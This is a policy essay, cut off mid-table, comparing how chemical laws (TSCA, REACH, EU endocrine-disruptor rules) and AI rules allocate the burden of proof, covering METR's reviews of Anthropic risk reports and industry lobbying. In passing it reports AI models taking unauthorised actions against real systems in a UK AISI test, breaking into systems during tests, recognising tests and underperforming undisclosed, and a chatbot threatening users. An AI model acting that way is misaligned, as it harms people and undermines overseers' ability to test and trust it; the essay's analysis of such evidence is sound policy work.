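Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Liebler, 2014), a law journal article that argues for stricter rules, describes how the Act worked at the time. The EPA could restrict a chemical only after finding that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which required weighing the chemical's benefits, its substitutes and the cost to the economy. The agency also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. If a company sued, the EPA had to support its decision with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than the usual one of whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

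The EPA usually lacked such evidence because companies did not have to produce it. The agency could order tests only if it already had enough information to suggest a risk or extensive exposure. The environmental scholar Richard Denison, whom Liebler quotes, called this a "classic Catch-22". Companies have introduced more than 82,000 synthetic chemicals in the United States, and in the Act's first 32 years the EPA required tests of about 200. In January 2014, the chemical MCHM leaked into West Virginia's Elk River and contaminated the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of people. State officials could not find any meaningful safety data on it.

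The EPA had plenty of data on asbestos but still failed to meet the standard of proof for a ban. After ten years of work, it ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they held that the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to protect people. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing, without properly working out the costs and benefits of the options in between. For the next quarter of a century, it did not ban another existing chemical under the same power.

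Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA must now ignore cost when it judges whether a risk is unreasonable. It still considers cost when it chooses a restriction, but it no longer has to prove that the restriction is the least burdensome. It can order tests more easily, and it must reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts. In March 2024, 33 years after the court's ruling, it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

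The EU adopted its own law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in 2006. A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it, with data on its hazards, or stay out of the European market. Officials call this principle "no data, no market". For substances of very high concern, REACH can also shift the burden of proof to companies. The EU sets a "sunset date", after which companies may use such a substance only with an authorisation, for which they must make the case. But authorities that want to restrict a chemical by the ordinary route must still show that its risk is unacceptable.

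| | US Act before 2016 | US Act since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the data? | Often nobody | Companies, if the EPA orders tests | Companies, before they sell |
| Who has to prove the case? | The EPA | The EPA | Companies seeking authorisation; authorities seeking a restriction |
| What do they have to prove? | Unreasonable risk after weighing costs, and that no lighter remedy would do | Unreasonable risk, leaving costs aside | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it; for a restriction, unacceptable risk |
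| What if the evidence is inconclusive? | The chemical stays on sale | Existing chemicals stay on sale; the EPA can hold back new ones | A chemical without data stays off the market; a registered one usually stays on |

The EU got far more data this way, but much of it was poor. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs REACH, reported that about three quarters of the files it checked in 2018 lacked important safety information. The agency often picks files in which it suspects a gap, so the share among all files was probably lower. But two German authorities found in 2015 that more than half the files they reviewed for high-volume chemicals failed at least one requirement. Companies had often skipped a test by arguing that results for a similar substance were enough. They could usually keep selling while the agency asked for more data, because their registrations remained valid. A duty to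 produce data achieves little unless someone checks the data and companies face consequences for poor files.

### What each kind of rule asks of an AI developer

A capability rule requires test results, which a developer can produce before release. Much of the evidence that a deployment rule requires doesn't exist until people are using the model, because it covers who uses the model, how often its safeguards fail and what has gone wrong so far.

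Test results may still be inconclusive. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. If the law had required proof, Anthropic could not have shown by testing alone that the model lacked this ability, and a regulator could not have shown that the model had it.

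Data from deployment arrive late and have gaps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some records of tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing records only while preparing material for METR. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then gave a worse rating to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A deployment rule would have relied on the better rating until the company found the gap.

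It is also easy to mistake one kind of evidence for the other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The figure therefore shows what the model may do without those safeguards, which matters if the model is stolen or tested internally, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would do the same when customers use it.

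### Whether to wait for evidence

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress, investors and academics made similar appeals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that governments that wait for evidence may never get it, because the people who hold it have reasons to withhold it.

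Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court may later see the documents. Harms that are hard to measure get less study. A good record may also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke up on its tenth.

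Their solution depends on the difference between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would place the burden of producing data on developers without deciding who bears the burden of proof for any later restriction.

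The history of the American chemicals law supports Casper and colleagues. The EPA could not act without data and could not demand data without already having some, a problem that a process rule would have solved. Casper and colleagues also disagree with the 17 academics they criticise less than the paper's tone suggests. Those academics asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, which is close to what Casper and colleagues say about substantive rules.

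Other parts of the argument are weaker. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. This shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that the letter's signatories did. Nearly all the biases they list would hide harm, and they say little about biases that could exaggerate it, such as the attention that a frightening result attracts. They also call the cost of registration practically negligible, which is fair, but an independent risk assessment costs much more. They answer that the leading developers have already promised to do most of this work, but that does little to help a small developer that has made no such promise. The Texas bill was also largely process regulation, and it might have made employers assess a job advertisement.

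### The price of precaution

The usual argument for acting without proof is the *precautionary principle*. In Druzin and colleagues' version, governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if delay could do irreversible harm. The principle has no agreed definition. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes a mild reading, which lets regulators act before anyone has proved cause and effect, and a strict one, which obliges them to regulate until it is clear that there is no danger of serious harm. She points out that the United States applies something like the strict reading to medicines and nuclear reactors, which are illegal until a regulator approves them, although Americans often think of the principle as European.

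The standard reply is that precaution also does harm, and sometimes causes deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because a ban creates risks too. Banning a model that finds software flaws, for instance, would deprive defenders of it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that a regulator who can imagine the end of the world need not choose the strictest rule available, and should also consider how people would respond as the danger developed.

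I think this reply succeeds against the strict reading but is much weaker against the mild one, which allows a regulator to count the costs of acting. But Kaminski warns that harms that are hard to quantify tend to drop out of the calculation, and that officials can present policy choices as technical ones. Regulators chose the hundredfold safety factor that toxicologists apply to animal studies, though it looks like a scientific finding.

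### One test, three defaults

An invented example shows how much the default matters. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 5 of them dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 models this test flags are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous (4 ÷ 13.5), even though most people would call the test fairly good. A model that passes has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous (1 ÷ 86.5).

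If the test is the only evidence, a regulator that must prove a model is more likely than not to be dangerous can't stop any release, because even a model that fails has only a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. If developers must instead prove that the chance is below 1 per cent, they can't release any model, because even one that passes has a 1.2 per cent chance. A legislature could also hold back only the models that fail.

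| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the regulator proves that danger is more likely than not | 5 | 0 |
| Hold back flagged models | 1 | 9.5 |
| Hold back unless the developer proves that the chance of danger is below 1 per cent | 0 | 95 |

Every row uses the same models and the same test. The public bears all the errors under the rule that favours release, while developers and their would-be customers bear them under the strictest rule.

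The best rule depends on how much harm each error does. Holding back the flagged models stops four dangerous releases but also blocks 9.5 safe ones, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times (9.5 ÷ 4) as much harm as holding back a safe model. Holding back the rest as well stops one more dangerous release and blocks another 85.5 safe ones, so a dangerous release would have to do more than 85.5 times as much harm. A ratio that high would be absurd for a model whose worst fault is bad tax advice, but it might be reasonable for one that could help to start a pandemic.

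A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If the regulator retested the 13.5 flagged models with an equally accurate test, it would flag 3.2 of the dangerous ones again and only 0.95 of the safe ones. A model that failed both tests would have a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, enough for a regulator to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. But requiring two failures would miss 1.8 dangerous models instead of 1.

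However, different tests of AI models often make the same errors. Evidence from 2026 indicates that some models recognise when they are being tested, and that some perform below their ability on certain tasks without disclosing it. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. If such behaviour cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 80 to 40 per cent, the test would catch 2 and miss 3, and the chance that a model which passed was dangerous would nearly triple, to 3.4 per cent. The testers would see only two fewer failures, which they might easily mistake for an improvement in safety.

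### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what proof a developer can currently offer. The report argues that catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend, is unlikely. The argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely across a model's behaviour as a whole, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

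Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

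The reviewers thus agreed with the conclusion but rejected much of the proof. Anthropic met a standard of "more likely than not", but it would have failed a legal requirement to rule out misalignment with confidence. Its argument also relies on the model's limited ability, so it gets weaker with each more capable model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

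Readers cannot check most of the reasons for the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That may be a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

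Outside review can still improve a developer's case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. Anthropic produced the data and made the argument, and METR chose how much proof to ask for. But METR cannot order a company to do anything, so a bad review would not by itself have taken any model out of use.

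Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to make such reviews more regular, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A legislature could use the levels as standards of proof, asking for more assurance where the possible harm is greater. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, and would probably gain work from the plan.

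Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people discuss auditing as if the science were further along than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make the kind of standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This is a serious objection to auditing a model's intentions, but it matters less for simpler questions, such as whether a company had its filters switched on. An auditor could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier without any theory of misalignment.

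### What "safe" can mean

A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. Each claim is uncertain, so developers tend to combine them. Suppose that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being able to cause a disaster, a 10 per cent chance of being inclined to, and a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. If these chances are independent, the combined risk is

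0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

Layers of protection against a dangerous model probably don't fail independently, because a model able to cause a disaster is also likely to be better at hiding bad aims and evading safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being this capable, that capability raises the chance of an undetected bad inclination to 30 per cent, and that a model with both has a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, fifteen times the 0.002 calculated by assuming independence. Several imperfect layers are better than one, but multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk.

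Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that no major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk. They want a public authority to set that number and the range of conditions it applies to. Testers would then use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. This separates the political decision about how much risk is too much from the technical job of measuring it. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system.

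The method suits brakes better than chatbots because it treats failures as random, as aviation engineers do, and does not cover deliberate attacks. Showing that failures are rare also takes a very large sample. If a system never fails in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for situations like those tested. Levy and Perl cite work in which trivial changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

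A useful safety claim has to specify the model version, the form of release, the safeguards, the harms the testers looked for and an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose withdrawing a finding automatically once its assumptions no longer hold. In a June progress report, METR (2026) likewise considered regular company-wide assessments more promising than checking each model at release.

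### Approval before release

Medicines regulators put nearly all the burden of proof on the company. The manufacturer must run and pay for the trials, and it cannot sell the drug until the regulator is satisfied. Carpenter and Ezell call this *approval regulation*, in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed to the next step. Testing and the veto strengthen each other, since a company that needs permission will run the tests the regulator wants. The company also has a reason to behave well between decisions, because its future profits depend on drugs the regulator has yet to approve.

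They ask what makes this work for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether the same conditions hold for advanced AI.

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that developers and users keep changing |
| Known companies | Drug makers with compliance staff | A few leading developers, perhaps many smaller ones later |
| Ways to measure the risk | Trials with many patients, known side effects | Few established signs of catastrophic risk |
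| Tests the regulator can see | Registered trials | Mostly private tests |
| Evasion that the regulator can detect | Insurers, doctors and police notice illegal drugs | Large data centres are visible; small changes and foreign developers may not be |

Carpenter and Ezell think the hardest problems are enforcement and, above all, the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk. A drug company can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody can run a comparable trial for AI catastrophes. Testers also tend to look for disasters that someone has already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that officials ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

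Even drug regulators approve many new medicines on indirect evidence called *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for how long and how well patients live. A capability test is also a surrogate, but nobody can yet check whether a model's high score in virology leads to more attacks, whereas doctors can later check whether smaller tumours meant longer lives.

An unapproved drug can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but a veto at launch comes too late to stop the theft of an AI model or a break-in during testing. The FDA's system partly addresses the risk of harm before approval by requiring clearance before a company can study a new drug in people. A regulator could similarly require permission for a large training run or risky internal tests, though it would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities.

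Companies also do not always supply the evidence they promise to produce after approval. They agreed to carry out 85 studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed 26 and submitted another 8 for review. An AI regulator that allowed a model's release on the promise of careful monitoring would face the same problem, with a product that changes much faster.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. American regulators gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale in 1906, but they could not block drugs before sale until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Regulators learned from lighter rules and from crises while the science of clinical trials developed. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could build up similar knowledge. But Carpenter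 and Ezell admit that gradual learning is a flawed approach to the worst harms, because a society may not recover from a crisis well enough to apply what it learned.

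## How chemical and AI companies have responded

Companies have to supply much of the evidence that these rules require, and they lose sales when a rule keeps a product off the market. In both fields they have tried to influence what the law covers. The European pesticide industry wanted regulators to estimate risk instead of banning substances by hazard. Many AI developers have asked for rules on uses instead of models, but AI developers are more divided than the pesticide industry was.

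### What pesticide makers asked for

Cefic, which represents European chemical companies, and the European Crop Protection Association (ECPA), which represents pesticide makers, led the industry's campaign. Neither rejected the WHO definition of an endocrine disruptor. Cefic's May 2016 brochure, *Setting the right criteria to identify endocrine disruptors*, accepts the definition but adds tests, including how potent the substance is, how severe the harm is, and whether people recover once exposure stops. Cefic opposed a separate class for suspected disruptors because companies could not tell from it which substances would face restrictions.

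Cefic argued that without potency the law would treat harmless substances as dangerous. It compared two painkillers: 500 milligrams of aspirin relieve a mild headache, while 500 milligrams of morphine relieve the pain after surgery. (That much morphine could kill a patient who isn't used to it, which illustrates potency better than Cefic intended.)

The industry's favourite example was coffee. In Cefic, ECPA and PlasticsEurope's *EU chemical, crop protection and plastics industries react to European Commission proposal* (2016), ECPA's director general warned that the proposed criteria could ban pesticides whose hormonal properties were no different from those of coffee. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the WHO definition requires harm, and Cefic's own brochure distinguishes substances that merely act on hormones from those that cause harm by doing so. The industry's underlying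 argument is reasonable, though. A hazard-based rule may ban a product that is safe in use, because laboratory tests can show harm at doses that nobody would ever take in.

The associations also objected to relying on exemptions. The Commission's 2016 draft would have exempted pesticides that posed a negligible risk, which was close to the risk assessment they wanted. In the joint statement, they still called this unacceptable because companies cannot plan new products around exemptions. A substance outside the definition would not need one, which helps explain why the industry put so much effort into the definition.

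Industry had allies with no products to sell, notably EFSA on risk assessment and the British and German authorities on potency.

Estimates of how many pesticides the cut-off would remove varied widely. PAN Europe (2016) reported that ECPA expected to lose "more than 37" and that a report for British farmers put the figure at 87, while PAN Europe considered 5 to 8 the most reliable estimate. By the autumn of 2026, PAN Europe's own list had reached 18, more than twice its estimate and about half of ECPA's, with assessments still under way. PAN Europe had earlier said that the Commission's 2013 draft could have led to bans on 31 pesticides. Its two estimates may rest on different criteria, but each also suited the argument it was making, first that the Commission was too slow and later that bans would be affordable.

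### The emails of 2013

The best evidence of what companies wanted is an email that the Commission later released, Bayer's *Notwendigkeit für Impact Assessment* ("Need for an impact assessment"), dated 7 June 2013. In it, the company's pesticide division asked the Commission's Secretariat-General to have the economic effects of the criteria assessed first. Bayer objected that the environment department's draft relied on hazard and abandoned the principles of risk assessment. It cited warnings in British and Irish studies that losing one important group of fungicides would cut yields by 20 per cent or more, and by nearly 40 per cent in some wet years.

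Bayer also argued on legal grounds that the Commission's guidelines called for an assessment of any proposal with significant effects, and that the Commission had already assessed 31 per cent of comparable non-binding proposals. Bayer had commissioned an analysis from a law firm and offered to discuss further arguments from it before the summer break.

On 2 July the Commission's secretary-general, Catherine Day, told the environment department that it did not need to prepare a recommendation on the criteria, and suggested a joint impact assessment. The Guardian reports that American trade officials had visited earlier that day to press for an assessment and a risk-based approach.

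The email proves that Bayer wanted officials to assess the cost to industry before they defined an endocrine disruptor, but not that it wanted delay for its own sake. In *A Toxic Affair*, an investigation with a campaign group, Horel accuses the industry of delaying tactics. Slama and colleagues infer that the most plausible explanation for the missed deadline is a wish to postpone the full application of the law. Cefic's director general denied it, saying that the industry needed clear criteria as soon as possible, according to CHEManager's *EU Denies Holding Back on EDCs Under Pressure* (2015). BASF, DuPont, Cefic and ECPA had also asked for an economic assessment first.

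It is also unclear how much the lobbying contributed to Day's decision. A timeline by PAN Europe, which blames industry, shows that the Commission's departments for health, enterprise, trade and agriculture all opposed the environment department's draft in June. A health official had reported complaints from many member states. Day might have stopped the draft without Bayer's email, though Bayer and its allies supplied the other departments with arguments. Horel found in *Logiques d'intérêt et santé publique* that the papers BASF, Bayer and ECPA attached to their emails to officials were industry-funded scientific articles.

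### The editors' ties to industry

Eleven days after Bayer's email, a group of scientists sent an open letter criticising the draft to Anne Glover, the Commission president's chief scientific adviser. The toxicology editors' editorial followed within weeks. That September, Horel and Bienkowski reported in *Scientists Critical of EU's Draft Chemical Regulation Policy Have Industry Ties* that 17 of the 18 editors had past or current links with regulated industries, none of which the editorial had disclosed, and that at least 40 of the letter's 71 signatories also had such links.

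The links vary enormously. Environmental Health News' *Science and conflicts of interest* lists them editor by editor:

| Editor | Link to industry |
|---|---|
| Bas Blaauboer | $529,370 in research funding from Cefic, 2008–2010 |
| Wolfgang Dekant | 18 consultancy contracts with undisclosed companies, 2007–2012 |
| Daniel Dietrich | Former expert for a research centre funded by chemical, pesticide and oil companies |
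| James Kehrer | $22,500 from a tobacco company in 1997 |
| Kerstin Stemmer | Doctoral thesis in collaboration with Bayer-Schering; later work with drug companies |
| Sonja von Aulock | None known |

Blaauboer's funding from Cefic matters most because Cefic was lobbying on the same law. Readers can learn very little about Kehrer's view of hormone thresholds from a tobacco company's payment sixteen years earlier, yet the "seventeen of eighteen" figure counts it the same as Blaauboer's funding.

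All the editors who answered the journalists denied that industry had influenced them. Dietrich said that an editorial needed no disclosure because it was "not a dataset that would influence any particular chemical", which is a poor defence of an editorial written to influence a law on hundreds of chemicals. Dekant said that nobody can do research any more without money from all sources. That may be true, but it is a reason to disclose the funding.

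The critics had interests too. Pete Myers, the founder of Environmental Health News, which published the investigation, had signed one of the replies to the editorial, as the article acknowledged. Many of the scientists who wrote to Glover belonged to EFSA's panels or had served on the Commission's scientific committees, according to the list printed with *Scientifically unfounded precaution drives European Commission's recommendations on EDC regulation*. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not determine whether endocrine disruptors have a safe threshold.

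No released document shows that Bayer or Cefic organised the letter or the editorial. ECPA publicly backed the letter after it appeared, but this shows only that ECPA found it useful. The Food Packaging Forum reported that Glover denied delaying the criteria.

### Three governments and two start-ups

The dispute over Europe's AI Act also began with companies objecting to a draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. In November, Italy, France and Germany responded with *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and that the Act should therefore regulate applications.

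For foundation models, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation". Each developer would follow a code of conduct and would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules, governments could consider penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The paper also rejected any two-tier approach, in which the most capable models would carry extra duties.

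There were reasonable arguments for this. Tests for dangerous abilities were crude in 2023, and a code is easier to revise than a law. An open letter from 150 European companies warned that heavy compliance costs and liability would hold back European developers. But the objection to two tiers applies poorly here, because the top tier would mostly have burdened the American rivals of European start-ups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cites an estimate from the time that put about ten developers in that tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. France and Germany may have hoped that their own companies would soon reach it.

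Two of those companies had good access to ministers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the German developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by another campaign group, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate only applications of AI models. The German government took the same position. The French developer Mistral employed 22 people, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister who had said in 2022, while in office, that "we need more regulation".

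These papers show what Aleph Alpha wanted, but not that it changed the German government's mind. Germany already hoped for an AI industry of its own, and Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March 2023. The evidence of influence is more direct in France. After dining with President Macron, the founder of Dust, another start-up, wrote that the state had announced a decision based on something he had said the week before.

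Some people suspected that Mistral was also lobbying for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in it in February 2024. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* confirms that the companies' negotiations overlapped with the lobbying, which is a good reason for disclosure. But Microsoft's own position counts against the suspicion. In October 2023 it told member states that rules for foundation models should cover only the most capable ones, while the three governments opposed any such tier.

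The governments lost on that point, and the final Act has two tiers. Mistral's chief executive still called the Act "perfectly manageable", which suggests that either lobbying had removed the worst burdens or earlier warnings had exaggerated them.

### Whose business each position suits

AI companies have disagreed with one another more openly than pesticide makers did. The table shows whether five developers supported California's bill SB 1047 and whether they signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.

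| Company | How it offered its leading models | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open weights | Opposed | Refused |
| Google | Its own services | Opposed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Its own services | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Its own services | Cautiously supported after amendments | Signed |
| xAI | Mostly its own services | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed the safety chapter only |

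OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its author, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), however, lists OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

Meta's opposition to the EU code suits its business. A company that publishes its models' weights cannot add safeguards later, so duties that depend on what a model can do are especially burdensome for it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft of the code "regulatory overreach". In July Meta announced that it would not sign the final version, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. But Mistral, which also publishes many of its models' weights, signed it.

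Business models explain much less about the other companies' positions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their models in much the same way, yet only Anthropic came out in favour of SB 1047. Anthropic already did much of what the bill required, so the bill would have cost it little and obliged its competitors to do the same. It had also warned of catastrophic risks since its founding, so either commercial advantage or concern about those risks could explain its letter to the governor.

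Microsoft changed its position during the European negotiations. In March 2023 it wanted rules on the risk of applications "and not on the technology", but by October it had accepted rules for the most capable models. It also wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. That exemption would have excluded internal models like the ones that broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026.

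Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests. The comparison is a stronger objection to compute thresholds than to the proposed duties, because those duties included regular checks by outside auditors, which are more like crash tests than rules for a car factory.

Developers have tended to favour rules on how AI is used, while companies that use AI often prefer rules on the models themselves. Uber complained that the Act would treat every AI system used in employment as high-risk, and Spotify worried about the high-risk categories in general. One exception is the chairman of Airbus, an aircraft maker, who helped to start the open letter against duties for model developers, perhaps because he expected developers to pass the cost on.

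In the United States, the disagreement has spread to election spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI rules in each state, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Brockman gave his money personally, so his donation does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's position. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

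### Definitions, evidence and promises

The closest AI equivalent of the potency proposal is the effort to raise the compute threshold in the AI Act. A higher threshold would keep every duty in place but apply the strictest ones to fewer models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for this to ease the burden on local companies. As with potency, independent experts supported a change for other reasons. Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, favoured revising the threshold and letting developers contest the classification of their models. In both cases the Commission could decide the matter without a new law, which made it an obvious target for lobbying. The comparison is imperfect because legislators expected to update the AI threshold as computing improved.

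*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, apparently from March 2026, is a more direct attempt to keep capability out of the law. It concerns a proposed ban on AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people. The paper supports an exemption for companies with effective safeguards and a clause to ensure that the ban does not stop developers from building the underlying abilities. That may be sensible for an image model with many legitimate uses, but people could remove the safeguards if the model's weights were published.

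Companies in both fields have also asked governments to gather more evidence before acting. Bayer wanted an economic assessment of the criteria. Sifted reported that a group of European companies sent a letter in 2025 asking for a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral's chief executive signed the letter, and his company agreed to sign the EU code the same month. The 2026 paper went further, asking for a pause until at least August 2028 to allow a "competitiveness-driven review", although the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Both the letter and the paper state their economic purpose openly.

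Appeals for more scientific evidence are harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues found that a paper by 17 academics calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. Casper and colleagues call these ties "conveniently hidden". That is too strong, because the jobs were public knowledge, but the paper should have disclosed them. The toxicology editors made a similar omission, and in both cases the argument still has to be judged on its merits.

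Documents from other industries show much worse conduct. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* says that around 1961 DuPont's toxicologists linked PFAS chemicals to enlarged livers in rats, and that the company suppressed the evidence. The essay warns that AI companies may also withhold what they learn. The released papers on endocrine disruptors and the AI Act show companies lobbying officials for rules that would cost them less, but none shows a company concealing a known harm.

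Voluntary commitments have played a much larger part in AI than in chemicals. In 2023 Google's chief executive met a European commissioner to announce a voluntary AI pact for the years before the Act took effect. The three governments' code of conduct would have made such promises the main form of control. Neither Cefic's brochure nor its joint statement with ECPA offered anything similar. The pesticides regulation already required a ban, which no manufacturer's promise could replace. AI developers were lobbying while legislators were still writing the law, so they could offer commitments as an alternative to it.

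## What the EU AI Act tests

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both tests. It classes applications of AI by what people use them for, and general-purpose models by what they can do. The Commission's original proposal was mainly about uses, but ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they added separate rules for models. Uuk, in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, considers this a successful adaptation, though he thinks the real test is enforcement. (He works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.)

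### Uses sorted in advance

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
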